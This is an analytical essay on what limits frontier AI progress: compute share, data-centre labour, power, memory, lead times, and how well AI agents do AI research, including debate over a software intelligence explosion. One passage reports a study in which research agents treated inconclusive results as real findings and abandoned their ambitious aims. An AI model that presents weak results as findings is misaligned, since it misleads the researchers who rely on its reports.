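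Anthropic spends more than $100,000 a month on an average employee, so neither fee would stop a frontier company from hiring someone it wanted. A small start-up would find it much harder to pay. The government has also recently replaced the random lottery for H-1B visas with one that favours higher wages, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*. This may even help frontier companies by giving well-paid AI researchers a better chance of getting a visa, but it reduces the chances of junior engineers who might become such researchers.

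### Who will build the data centres?

Muppidi and Huang report that Tom Brown, who runs compute at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that there was a "huge shortage" of the power and labour needed to meet demand for AI. Associated Builders and Contractors, an American trade association, estimated in January that the construction industry needed to attract about 349,000 extra workers in 2026, down from 439,000 a year earlier. The fall suggests that the national shortage of construction workers was easing even as data centre construction grew, though the figures cover all kinds of building and employers have an interest in stressing shortages.

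A rough calculation suggests that data centres need not exhaust the national supply of construction workers. Suppose American AI data centres grow from 15 GW at the end of 2025 to 50 GW at the end of 2030, or 7 GW a year, and each takes two years to build. About 14 GW would then be under construction at any time. If each gigawatt needed 3,000 workers, as at OpenAI's roughly one-gigawatt Abilene site, that would require about 42,000 people, or half a percent of the more than 8 million who work in American construction. The busiest stages would need larger crews, and building power plants and power lines would require additional workers.

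The shortage is more serious in particular trades and places. If half of the 42,000 were electricians, they would be almost 3% of all electricians in the country. Many would have to travel, since Abilene has only about 130,000 people and cannot supply 3,000 skilled builders by itself. The country also cannot train electricians quickly, because an apprenticeship usually takes four or five years.

AI companies can afford to outbid other builders for workers. The typical American electrician earned about $62,000 in 2024. Even if a worker on a remote data centre costs $150,000 a year, including overtime, travel and housing, a crew of 3,000 would cost $900 million over two years, less than 3% of the price of a one-gigawatt site. Doubling everyone's pay would be worthwhile if it let the site open about seven weeks earlier, because an idle site loses more than $7 billion a year. The extra workers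 would mostly come from other projects, so homes, hospitals and factories might take longer to build.

### Does the small wage bill rule out a talent bottleneck?

Anthropic's compute cost almost six times as much as its staff in the third quarter of 2026. But the accounts left out restricted stock units, an important part of many employees' pay, which become shares if the employee stays long enough. Anthropic could not start counting their cost until it went public, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains.

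Anthropic expected to record $8.2 billion of this cost on the day of the offering and another $24.1 billion over about two years, the latter at roughly $3 billion a quarter. Adding that quarterly amount to the third quarter's staff costs would raise them from $1.7 billion to $4.7 billion. Staff would then make up almost a quarter of operating costs, up from a tenth, but would still cost half as much as compute.

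An input that accounts for a very small share of spending, such as electricity, can still be a bottleneck. Asking which shortage has held a company back is more useful than comparing shares of spending.

Compute was the main limit at Anthropic. The company increased its staff more than fivefold in 21 months, and few people left. Over the same period, it had to limit customers' use of Claude and buy expensive compute at short notice. Brown, who is in charge of buying compute, calls it "very clearly the bottleneck" for Anthropic's progress. Someone in his role might be expected to think so, but the company's behaviour supports his view. However, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that competition for qualified staff is exceptionally intense and has become much worse.

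A newcomer with enough money to rent chips may still struggle to hire people who have run large training runs, because the leading companies can offer them more compute and shares that are easier to sell. Having famous researchers does not guarantee success. Thinking Machines had released only one product by January 2026, and Safe Superintelligence had released none, though both were still young and had far less compute than the leaders.

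People could also become scarcer relative to compute at the leading companies. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and its staff about 2.7-fold, so compute spending per employee has risen by about half each year. If this continues, the company will need either more good ideas from each researcher or AI systems that can do part of the research.

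## Can AI systems do the work of scarce researchers?

AI companies already use their own models for much of the work of building the next ones. If a model could do everything a researcher does, a company short of researchers could run more copies of it. Talent would no longer be a separate limit, and compute would matter even more, because the company would need chips to run both its AI researchers and their experiments. If models can do only part of the job, progress will still depend on the people who do the rest.

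Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several shortages that could slow this loop. A company could run short of people for the tasks that AI cannot do, of data, or of compute to run the AI systems that do research, test their ideas or train the next model. Much of the debate is about compute for testing ideas, since AI research mostly proceeds by trial and error.

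### More researchers, the same number of chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for two inputs is:

*Y* = (*aK*<sup>*r*</sup> + (1 − *a*)*L*<sup>*r*</sup>)<sup>1/*r*</sup>

Here *Y* is research output, *K* is compute for experiments and *L* is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight on compute is *a*, and *r* sets how well the two inputs replace each other, with an elasticity of 1/(1 − *r*). If *r* is below zero, compute and labour are complements, so a lot of one is of limited use without more of the other. If *r* is above zero, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of compute.

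Suppose *a* is 0.5 and a company starts with one unit of each input, so its output is 1. AI researchers then raise *L* to 10 while *K* stays at 1.

- With *r* = −1, the sum in the brackets is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and output is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. More labour can only shrink the second term towards zero, so output can never pass 1/0.5 = 2.
- With *r* = 0.5, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.16 = 2.08, and output is 2.08 squared, or about 4.3. It has no ceiling.

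The table also includes two values of *r* from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. An estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to −0.4, and Forethought thinks the value for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

| *r* | Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
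|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |

With ten times the labour, the rows for −0.4 and −0.2 show similar results, although one ceiling is almost six times as high as the other. A company could therefore get good results from its first AI researchers without knowing how soon a lack of chips would stop further gains.

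### What do AI companies' budgets show?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from what AI companies buy. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Their data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

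Counting compute directly gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Counting experiments instead, by dividing each company's research compute by the compute it used for training, gave −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

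The two results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as it became much cheaper relative to wages, as one would expect if compute can substitute for researchers. But frontier models grew so fast that experiments close to their size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share on compute, which suggests that they cannot replace these experiments with more researchers.

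The data cannot show which approach is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which their second estimate is supposed to measure. It also fits poorly with Denain and Wu's finding that OpenAI's final training runs used less than a tenth of its research and development compute that year, though the two studies may separate research from training differently. The staff numbers include people in sales and operations, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

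The answer matters because it decides whether AI researchers could set off runaway progress without new chips, which is often called a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu describe the improvement of algorithms as follows, where *A* is their quality:

speed of improvement = *θ* × *A*<sup>*φ*</sup> × *Y*<sup>*λ*</sup>

The constant *θ* sets the overall pace. A higher *φ* means that good algorithms make the next improvement easier to find, and *λ* is below 1 if researchers working in parallel hinder each other or duplicate work. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers, which raises *Y*. If labour and compute are substitutes, progress can keep accelerating when *φ* + *λ* is above 1. If they are complements, *Y* hits a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if *φ* alone is above 1. With *φ* that high, even a fixed team of humans would eventually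 produce runaway progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

### Could AI researchers manage with less compute?

Forethought's main reply is that although researchers need experiments, better algorithms reduce the computation each one requires. If a new method halves the calculations needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with such models. AI systems doing research could also plan experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones.

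Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers can now run fewer experiments close to the size of frontier models than they could ten years ago. Forethought argues that progress would have slowed if such experiments were the bottleneck. This weakens an objection a sceptic might raise, that only near-frontier experiments count and their number stays fixed because better algorithms also go into larger frontier models. It is also a good reason to doubt Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate.

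Economic estimates from other industries also describe the effect of adding workers to a factory, so they are little guide to the effect of much cleverer or faster workers. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee, and the median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the same improvement in a factory's workers would be very unlikely to speed up production that much.

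Forethought concludes that compute probably would not hold back a software intelligence explosion early on but could well do so later. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year, without more hardware.

There are also reasons to expect less from AI systems that do research. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the past gain in efficiency may come from a handful of innovations that work better the more compute a training run uses. AI systems limited to small experiments could easily overlook such an innovation. Phil Trammell, whose July 2026 report appears in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, adds that millions of these systems would still have to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results.

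Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Ho and Whitfill think, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that the existing data are too unreliable to support either side and that controlled experiments would be the best way to improve them.

### How good are AI systems at research?

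AI systems do best when a person has already chosen the goal and success can be measured automatically. Anthropic tests each model it releases by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

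Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on an AI safety problem, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

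Inventing a new method is harder. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, without internet access. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the other models. But none of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and the best results combined ingredients similar to those in published work.

Open questions, whose answers can't be scored automatically, are harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

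The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to the human authors' ideas. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated inconclusive results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats instead of designing better experiments. The human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

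Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading and might have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so they are less likely to be peculiar to one model. Companies have since released stronger models, but judgement about real work is still a problem. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

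### Faster engineering and better questions

The same division appears inside AI companies. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. This saved OpenAI's researchers several weeks, but the researchers themselves had decided that Luna was worth building.

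OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

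OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that they credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Post-training and safety-monitoring researchers still credited people with all the ideas they named.

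AI systems seem to be getting better at smaller research decisions. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64%. Because the sample included only poor choices by researchers, the result does not mean that Claude has better judgement overall. The comparison also covered only the next step in a project, which is easier to choose than the project itself.

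The tasks that AI cannot do may limit how much it speeds up research. A researcher who spends a fifth of each project deciding what to study and whether to trust the results could finish at most five times as many projects if AI did everything else instantly. To exceed that limit, AI would have to take over some of those decisions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an economic model that distinguishes two effects of better AI, getting more work out of each chip and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do.

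### How much faster are AI companies moving?

The median OpenAI researcher used agents 56 times as much in June 2026 as in November 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, which means use doubled about every five weeks. Their use kept growing, from a little over $600 a day at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October. By then agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day for each researcher, up from 0.5 in May.

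These figures measure researchers' use of AI, and progress has not risen nearly as much. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI says it expects overall progress to lag behind usage because research has many possible bottlenecks. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the first part of the year needed a person to step in at least once.

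Code is an imperfect measure too. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Kwa (2026), of the non-profit METR, calculates that writing eight times as much code should make a researcher more than twice as productive if the code is as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

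METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying its internal data. Its report of 5 November 2026 is the best outside evidence so far. On an index that combines many tests, the capabilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

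METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered this figure very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful because it could help competitors move faster. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

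The acceleration at OpenAI looks smaller. On the company's own version of the index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for frontier models since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The comparison may miss a recent speedup, because the two figures cover different models and OpenAI's researchers were not yet using agents heavily for most of the period.

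Even a doubling at Anthropic was more than many experts had expected. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, but that the pace could increase further.

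### Does compute become the only limit?

METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public version. Even if METR is right, its finding does not show that AI researchers can do without compute, because Anthropic's compute supply was growing fast throughout.

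OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its compute. They would apparently rather lose a large minority of their colleagues than their agents. Losing 30% of their compute would seem to hurt about as much as losing 40% of the team, which suggests that compute is somewhat scarcer than people. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers are only a rough guide.

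AI agents that do research also need compute. At a list price of $2,400 a day, the agents used by one median researcher would cost $600,000 over 250 working days, more than the roughly $460,000 a year that Anthropic spends on an average employee's cash pay, benefits and payroll taxes. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use agents most each use at least $23,000 worth a day, or almost $6 million a year. Running the agents costs OpenAI much less than these list prices, but when chips are scarce, it has to take the capacity from paying customers or from experiments. AI can therefore ease a shortage of engineers only by adding to the demand for chips. The people who choose what to study remain hard to replace.

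## How long can the leading companies' computing power keep growing this fast?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's total roughly tripled. A company's compute can grow faster than the world's total only while the company can take a larger share of the supply.

### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI studied how large a single training run could become by 2030 if companies were willing to pay for it. The compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

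| Limit | What one developer could have by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 GW, spread over several sites | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Communication delay | A minimum time for each training step | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

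The last limit is that training happens in steps, and each step must wait for the previous one to finish. More chips can process a larger batch of examples in the same time, but beyond a certain batch size the extra examples teach the model little. A larger run then needs more steps, and each step takes time because signals must pass through the model and between chips.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, about 10,000 times the computation behind GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to run short first and chips second. It based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation, but better chips (fourfold), less precise arithmetic (twofold) and longer runs (threefold) would together reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

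The forecast has held up fairly well. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025, and fourfold annual growth from there would reach 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> in late 2029. But developers have published little about their training runs since early 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether that pace has continued.

Power capacity has grown faster than the study assumed. It projected that AI data centres in the United States would grow from about 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, but they had probably already reached about 15 GW by the end of 2025.

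Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, widened the question to include investment and total compute. It found no convincing reason for the trends to break before 2030, though a shift in investor sentiment, tight regulation or a shortage of chips or power could slow them. It estimated that the hardware for the largest models of 2030 would cost about $200 billion.

The 2025 report also noted that training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year, while the world's installed compute was growing only 2.3-fold. Runs could grow faster than the total because one frontier run used only about 2.5% of it. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have since 2024, a frontier run five years later will need 26% of it if runs grow fourfold a year, and 80% if they grow fivefold, which no single company is likely to get. Longer runs would lower these shares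 somewhat.

### Who had the compute at the end of 2025?

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute each lab used for research, training and inference. The shares are based on the assumption that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of the world's operating compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
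| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

OpenAI's figure is among the most reliable, because the company disclosed that it had 1.9 GW. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gives a similar figure, 1.64 million.

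The figure for Anthropic is based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of power. OpenAI is a competitor and was trying to impress investors, so Epoch AI allowed for a larger error. Epoch AI also estimates that about half of that power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do roughly a quarter less work per watt than Anthropic's other chips.

The five labs had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the labs had 38% of them; if it takes six, 12 million were running and the labs had just over half. The labs therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, though not by a wide margin. Much of the rest was used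 to select social media posts and advertisements, run open models or serve smaller AI developers.

### Contracted capacity and running capacity

For late 2026 the available figures are in gigawatts, and many of them describe contracts for capacity that nobody has built yet.

Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 GW of computing capacity in 2026, two and a half times its 2025 figure. In May, however, some outside forecasters had expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to reach 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for late 2026.

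OpenAI announced in 2026 that it had reached its goal of 10 GW in the United States, originally set for 2029, but it was counting contracted capacity. It had signed for 3 of the 10 GW in the previous 90 days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, and was running only 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. In August, SB Energy, a SoftBank company, leased OpenAI a campus planned for another 10 GW (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The same month, Nvidia said OpenAI had committed to 12 GW by 2030, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

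These numbers can't simply be added up, since one may cover the chips and another the buildings that will hold them. Plans also fall through. OpenAI paused a project in Britain because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway.

Other projects arrive late. SemiAnalysis found that a site for Oracle had slipped to 2029 because it lacked a gas pipeline. But the firm expected the cloud company CoreWeave to have 1.7 GW running by the end of 2026, as CoreWeave had promised.

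A data centre's owner may not be its user. SemiAnalysis forecasts that SpaceX will reach 10 GW in 2027, but SpaceX rents all of its first Colossus site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. The deal increased Anthropic's compute by a quarter from its level at the end of 2025, but added no chips to the world's supply.

### How much room is left?

OpenAI and Anthropic together used roughly 15% to 20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they start at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's grows threefold. Their share then rises by a third each year:

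share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)<sup>*t*</sup>

Epoch AI did this calculation in May 2026. Chip sales have since turned out to be growing more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year, so the table repeats the calculation with that rate.

| Years from the start | Share if the world grows threefold | Share if the world grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
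| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | More than 100% |
| 5 | 84% | |

If the world's computing power triples each year, the two companies would reach 40% of it in about two and a half years and 80% in about five. If it grows 2.5-fold each year, they would reach 40% in about one and a half years and 80% in about three. Counting from the end of 2025, those dates are around mid-2027 and the end of 2028. The 2.5-fold calculation assumes that chip sales and the installed stock grow at the same rate, which is nearly true at present.

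The room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute would probably run out well before that share reached 80%. In the faster case, everybody else's compute doubles in the first year and grows 1.8-fold in the second, but shrinks by 7% in the third. Google and Meta are unlikely to accept such a decline, because they own about a third of the world's AI compute and have their own labs to supply. If all five leading labs tried to grow fourfold a year from a combined share of 38%, they would need every AI chip in the world after about two years.

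Anthropic's progress in 2026 looks closer to the slower case. If its 3.5 GW came with the usual gains in efficiency, the company had about 4 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That would be 8% or 9% of all chips sold by the end of the year, compared with 6% a year earlier.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, predicted less concentration. Under its forecast, the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027, and each of the two or three largest users would have 15% to 20% of them. The world is on course for about 125 million, slightly more than predicted. In the faster case in the table, OpenAI and Anthropic would have an average of 25% each by then.

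Once the leading companies can no longer increase their share of the world's computing power, theirs can grow only as fast as the total. For it to keep growing fourfold a year, the whole industry would have to speed up. Performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year, so spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Capital expenditure on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to pass $7 trillion in 2029. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure has been growing by about 70% a year, far below the roughly 170% required.

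Even if spending stopped rising, the world's computing power would still nearly double in the following year, because the new chips would be better and most of the old ones would keep running.

### Do bigger projects slow growth by themselves?

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in computing power would slow even if money were plentiful, because larger projects have longer lead times (roughly, the time from planning a project to using the resulting model).

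| Compute investment by one lab | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | New machines in an existing chip factory | 2 years |
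| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in computing power takes about a year longer than the last. These delays add up because investors don't know what a thousandfold expansion would earn, so they prefer to expand in stages and see the results of each before paying for the next. A thousandfold increase in three tenfold stages would take three years if each stage took one year, but six if the stages took one, two and three years.

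Long waits also make it harder to order the right amount of computing power. Amodei has called future demand a "cone of uncertainty". If demand could grow threefold to tenfold a year, it could be 3 to 10 times today's level after one year and 9 to 100 times after two.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, which then had about $15 billion worth of compute, would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030 if the existing trend continued, but only around 2035 with longer lead times. It acknowledged that the true effect of longer lead times could be half as large.

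The slowdown has not shown up yet. Epoch AI's forecast assumed that OpenAI's compute investment would grow 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or more than tripled each year.

One reason is that companies such as Anthropic have signed long contracts without waiting for results. Investors also saw encouraging results sooner than the argument assumes, because customers were paying for models running on existing chips while the next sites were being built. Epoch AI (2026) found that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. It has since grown more slowly, reaching about $131 billion in the autumn, a rate that would multiply it by about two and a half in a year.

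The leading companies can also avoid construction delays by renting chips that others have already installed, as Anthropic did at Colossus. This becomes harder as their share of the world's compute rises. More of their growth will then have to come from new data centres and chip factories, so lead times will constrain them much more.

Companies are looking for ways to shorten the wait. Anthropic originally wanted larger sites but now considers some as small as 50 megawatts, The Indian Express reports. Altman's more ambitious plan is for AI-controlled robots to make chips, turbines and solar panels and then build data centres. According to *Сэм Альтман рассказал, как OpenAI собирается автоматизировать строительство дата-центров* (2026), he put the cost of building and running a gigawatt of capacity for five years at $70 billion and said $20 billion would be far more attractive. Robots that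 can do all this do not exist yet, so the plan is a weak reason to expect shorter lead times this decade.

### Which shortage comes first?

People close to the industry give different answers, partly because they are talking about different years.

| Who | When | What limits growth | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2024 | Power, then chips | Largest training run by 2030 |
| Epoch AI | March 2026 | High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging | Chip production in 2025 |
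| Epoch AI | May 2026 | World compute production, once the leaders use most of it | Within a few years |
| Epoch AI | August 2026 | Something other than financing | Near term |
| Tom Brown, Anthropic | September 2026 | Compute, with power and labour short too | Present |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2026 | Memory and other components | Present |
| SK Hynix | 2026 | Memory | Until 2030 |

Brown's answer leaves the underlying shortage unclear, because a company that rents its compute sees only that it can't get enough, whether its supplier lacks memory chips, a grid connection or electricians. While working on a data centre for Anthropic in New York, TeraWulf had to compete for electricians with the builders of a football stadium.

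Installation times help to distinguish between these explanations. If power and buildings were scarcer than chips, delivered chips would sit unused for longer. At CoreWeave, that delay fell from about three months in May 2025 to weeks by the end of the year. One company's experience isn't conclusive, but it fits the evidence that memory makers have sold most of what they can produce. Memory is therefore the most likely limit on the world's total computing power in 2026 and 2027, while electricity supply determines where and how soon particular sites open.

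That could change as new memory factories open. In November 2026 Altman warned that several chip makers were planning around the same few customers, even though there is a limit to how fast companies can build data centres. If he is right, chips could become easier to get than data centres to run them in.

Electricity also looks like a much tighter limit towards 2030. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year for five years from the end of 2025 and chips' energy efficiency kept improving at its recent rate, the world's AI data centres would need between 360 and 700 GW, up from about 30 GW. US power plants produced an average of 477 GW in 2023. If AI data centres had the 156 GW that McKinsey projects for 2030, compute could only roughly double each year.

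OpenAI's own plans also suggest that growth will slow. Quartz (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI told investors it expected to have a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts within about a year and 30 GW by 2030. If it has 12 GW at the end of 2027, reaching 30 GW three years later requires growth of 36% a year. With more efficient chips, its compute would roughly double each year, compared with the fourfold growth of 2024 and 2025. OpenAI may raise the target, but its current plans, the largest any company has published, imply that its fastest growth will end around 2027.

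## How much does the pace of AI progress depend on computing power?

AI models improve partly because researchers find better methods, which get more out of the same chips. If the leading companies' compute grew half as fast, their models would therefore not necessarily improve half as fast. How much progress would slow depends on whether researchers could keep finding such methods, and benefit from them, with less compute.

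### From compute to capability

The oldest way to turn compute into a better model is a larger pre-training run, with a bigger network and more text. The results follow a scaling law, a regular relation between compute and error. Some of a model's error in predicting text is unavoidable, since nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. The rest falls as compute grows:

avoidable error = constant × compute<sup>−*a*</sup>

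Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent *a* of 0.093 for small language models, so ten times the compute removes about 19% of the avoidable error. Another tenfold increase removes 19% of what remains. Companies therefore have to keep multiplying their compute to improve steadily, and researchers measure progress on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase counts as an equal step.

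Companies also use compute for experiments to find better methods, and for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. A finished model can also use more compute by thinking longer before it answers. Reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, combine reinforcement learning with longer thinking. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to these models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have, though each answer costs more. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster at about the time reasoning models appeared. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is hard to check, because reinforcement learning needs a clear signal of success.

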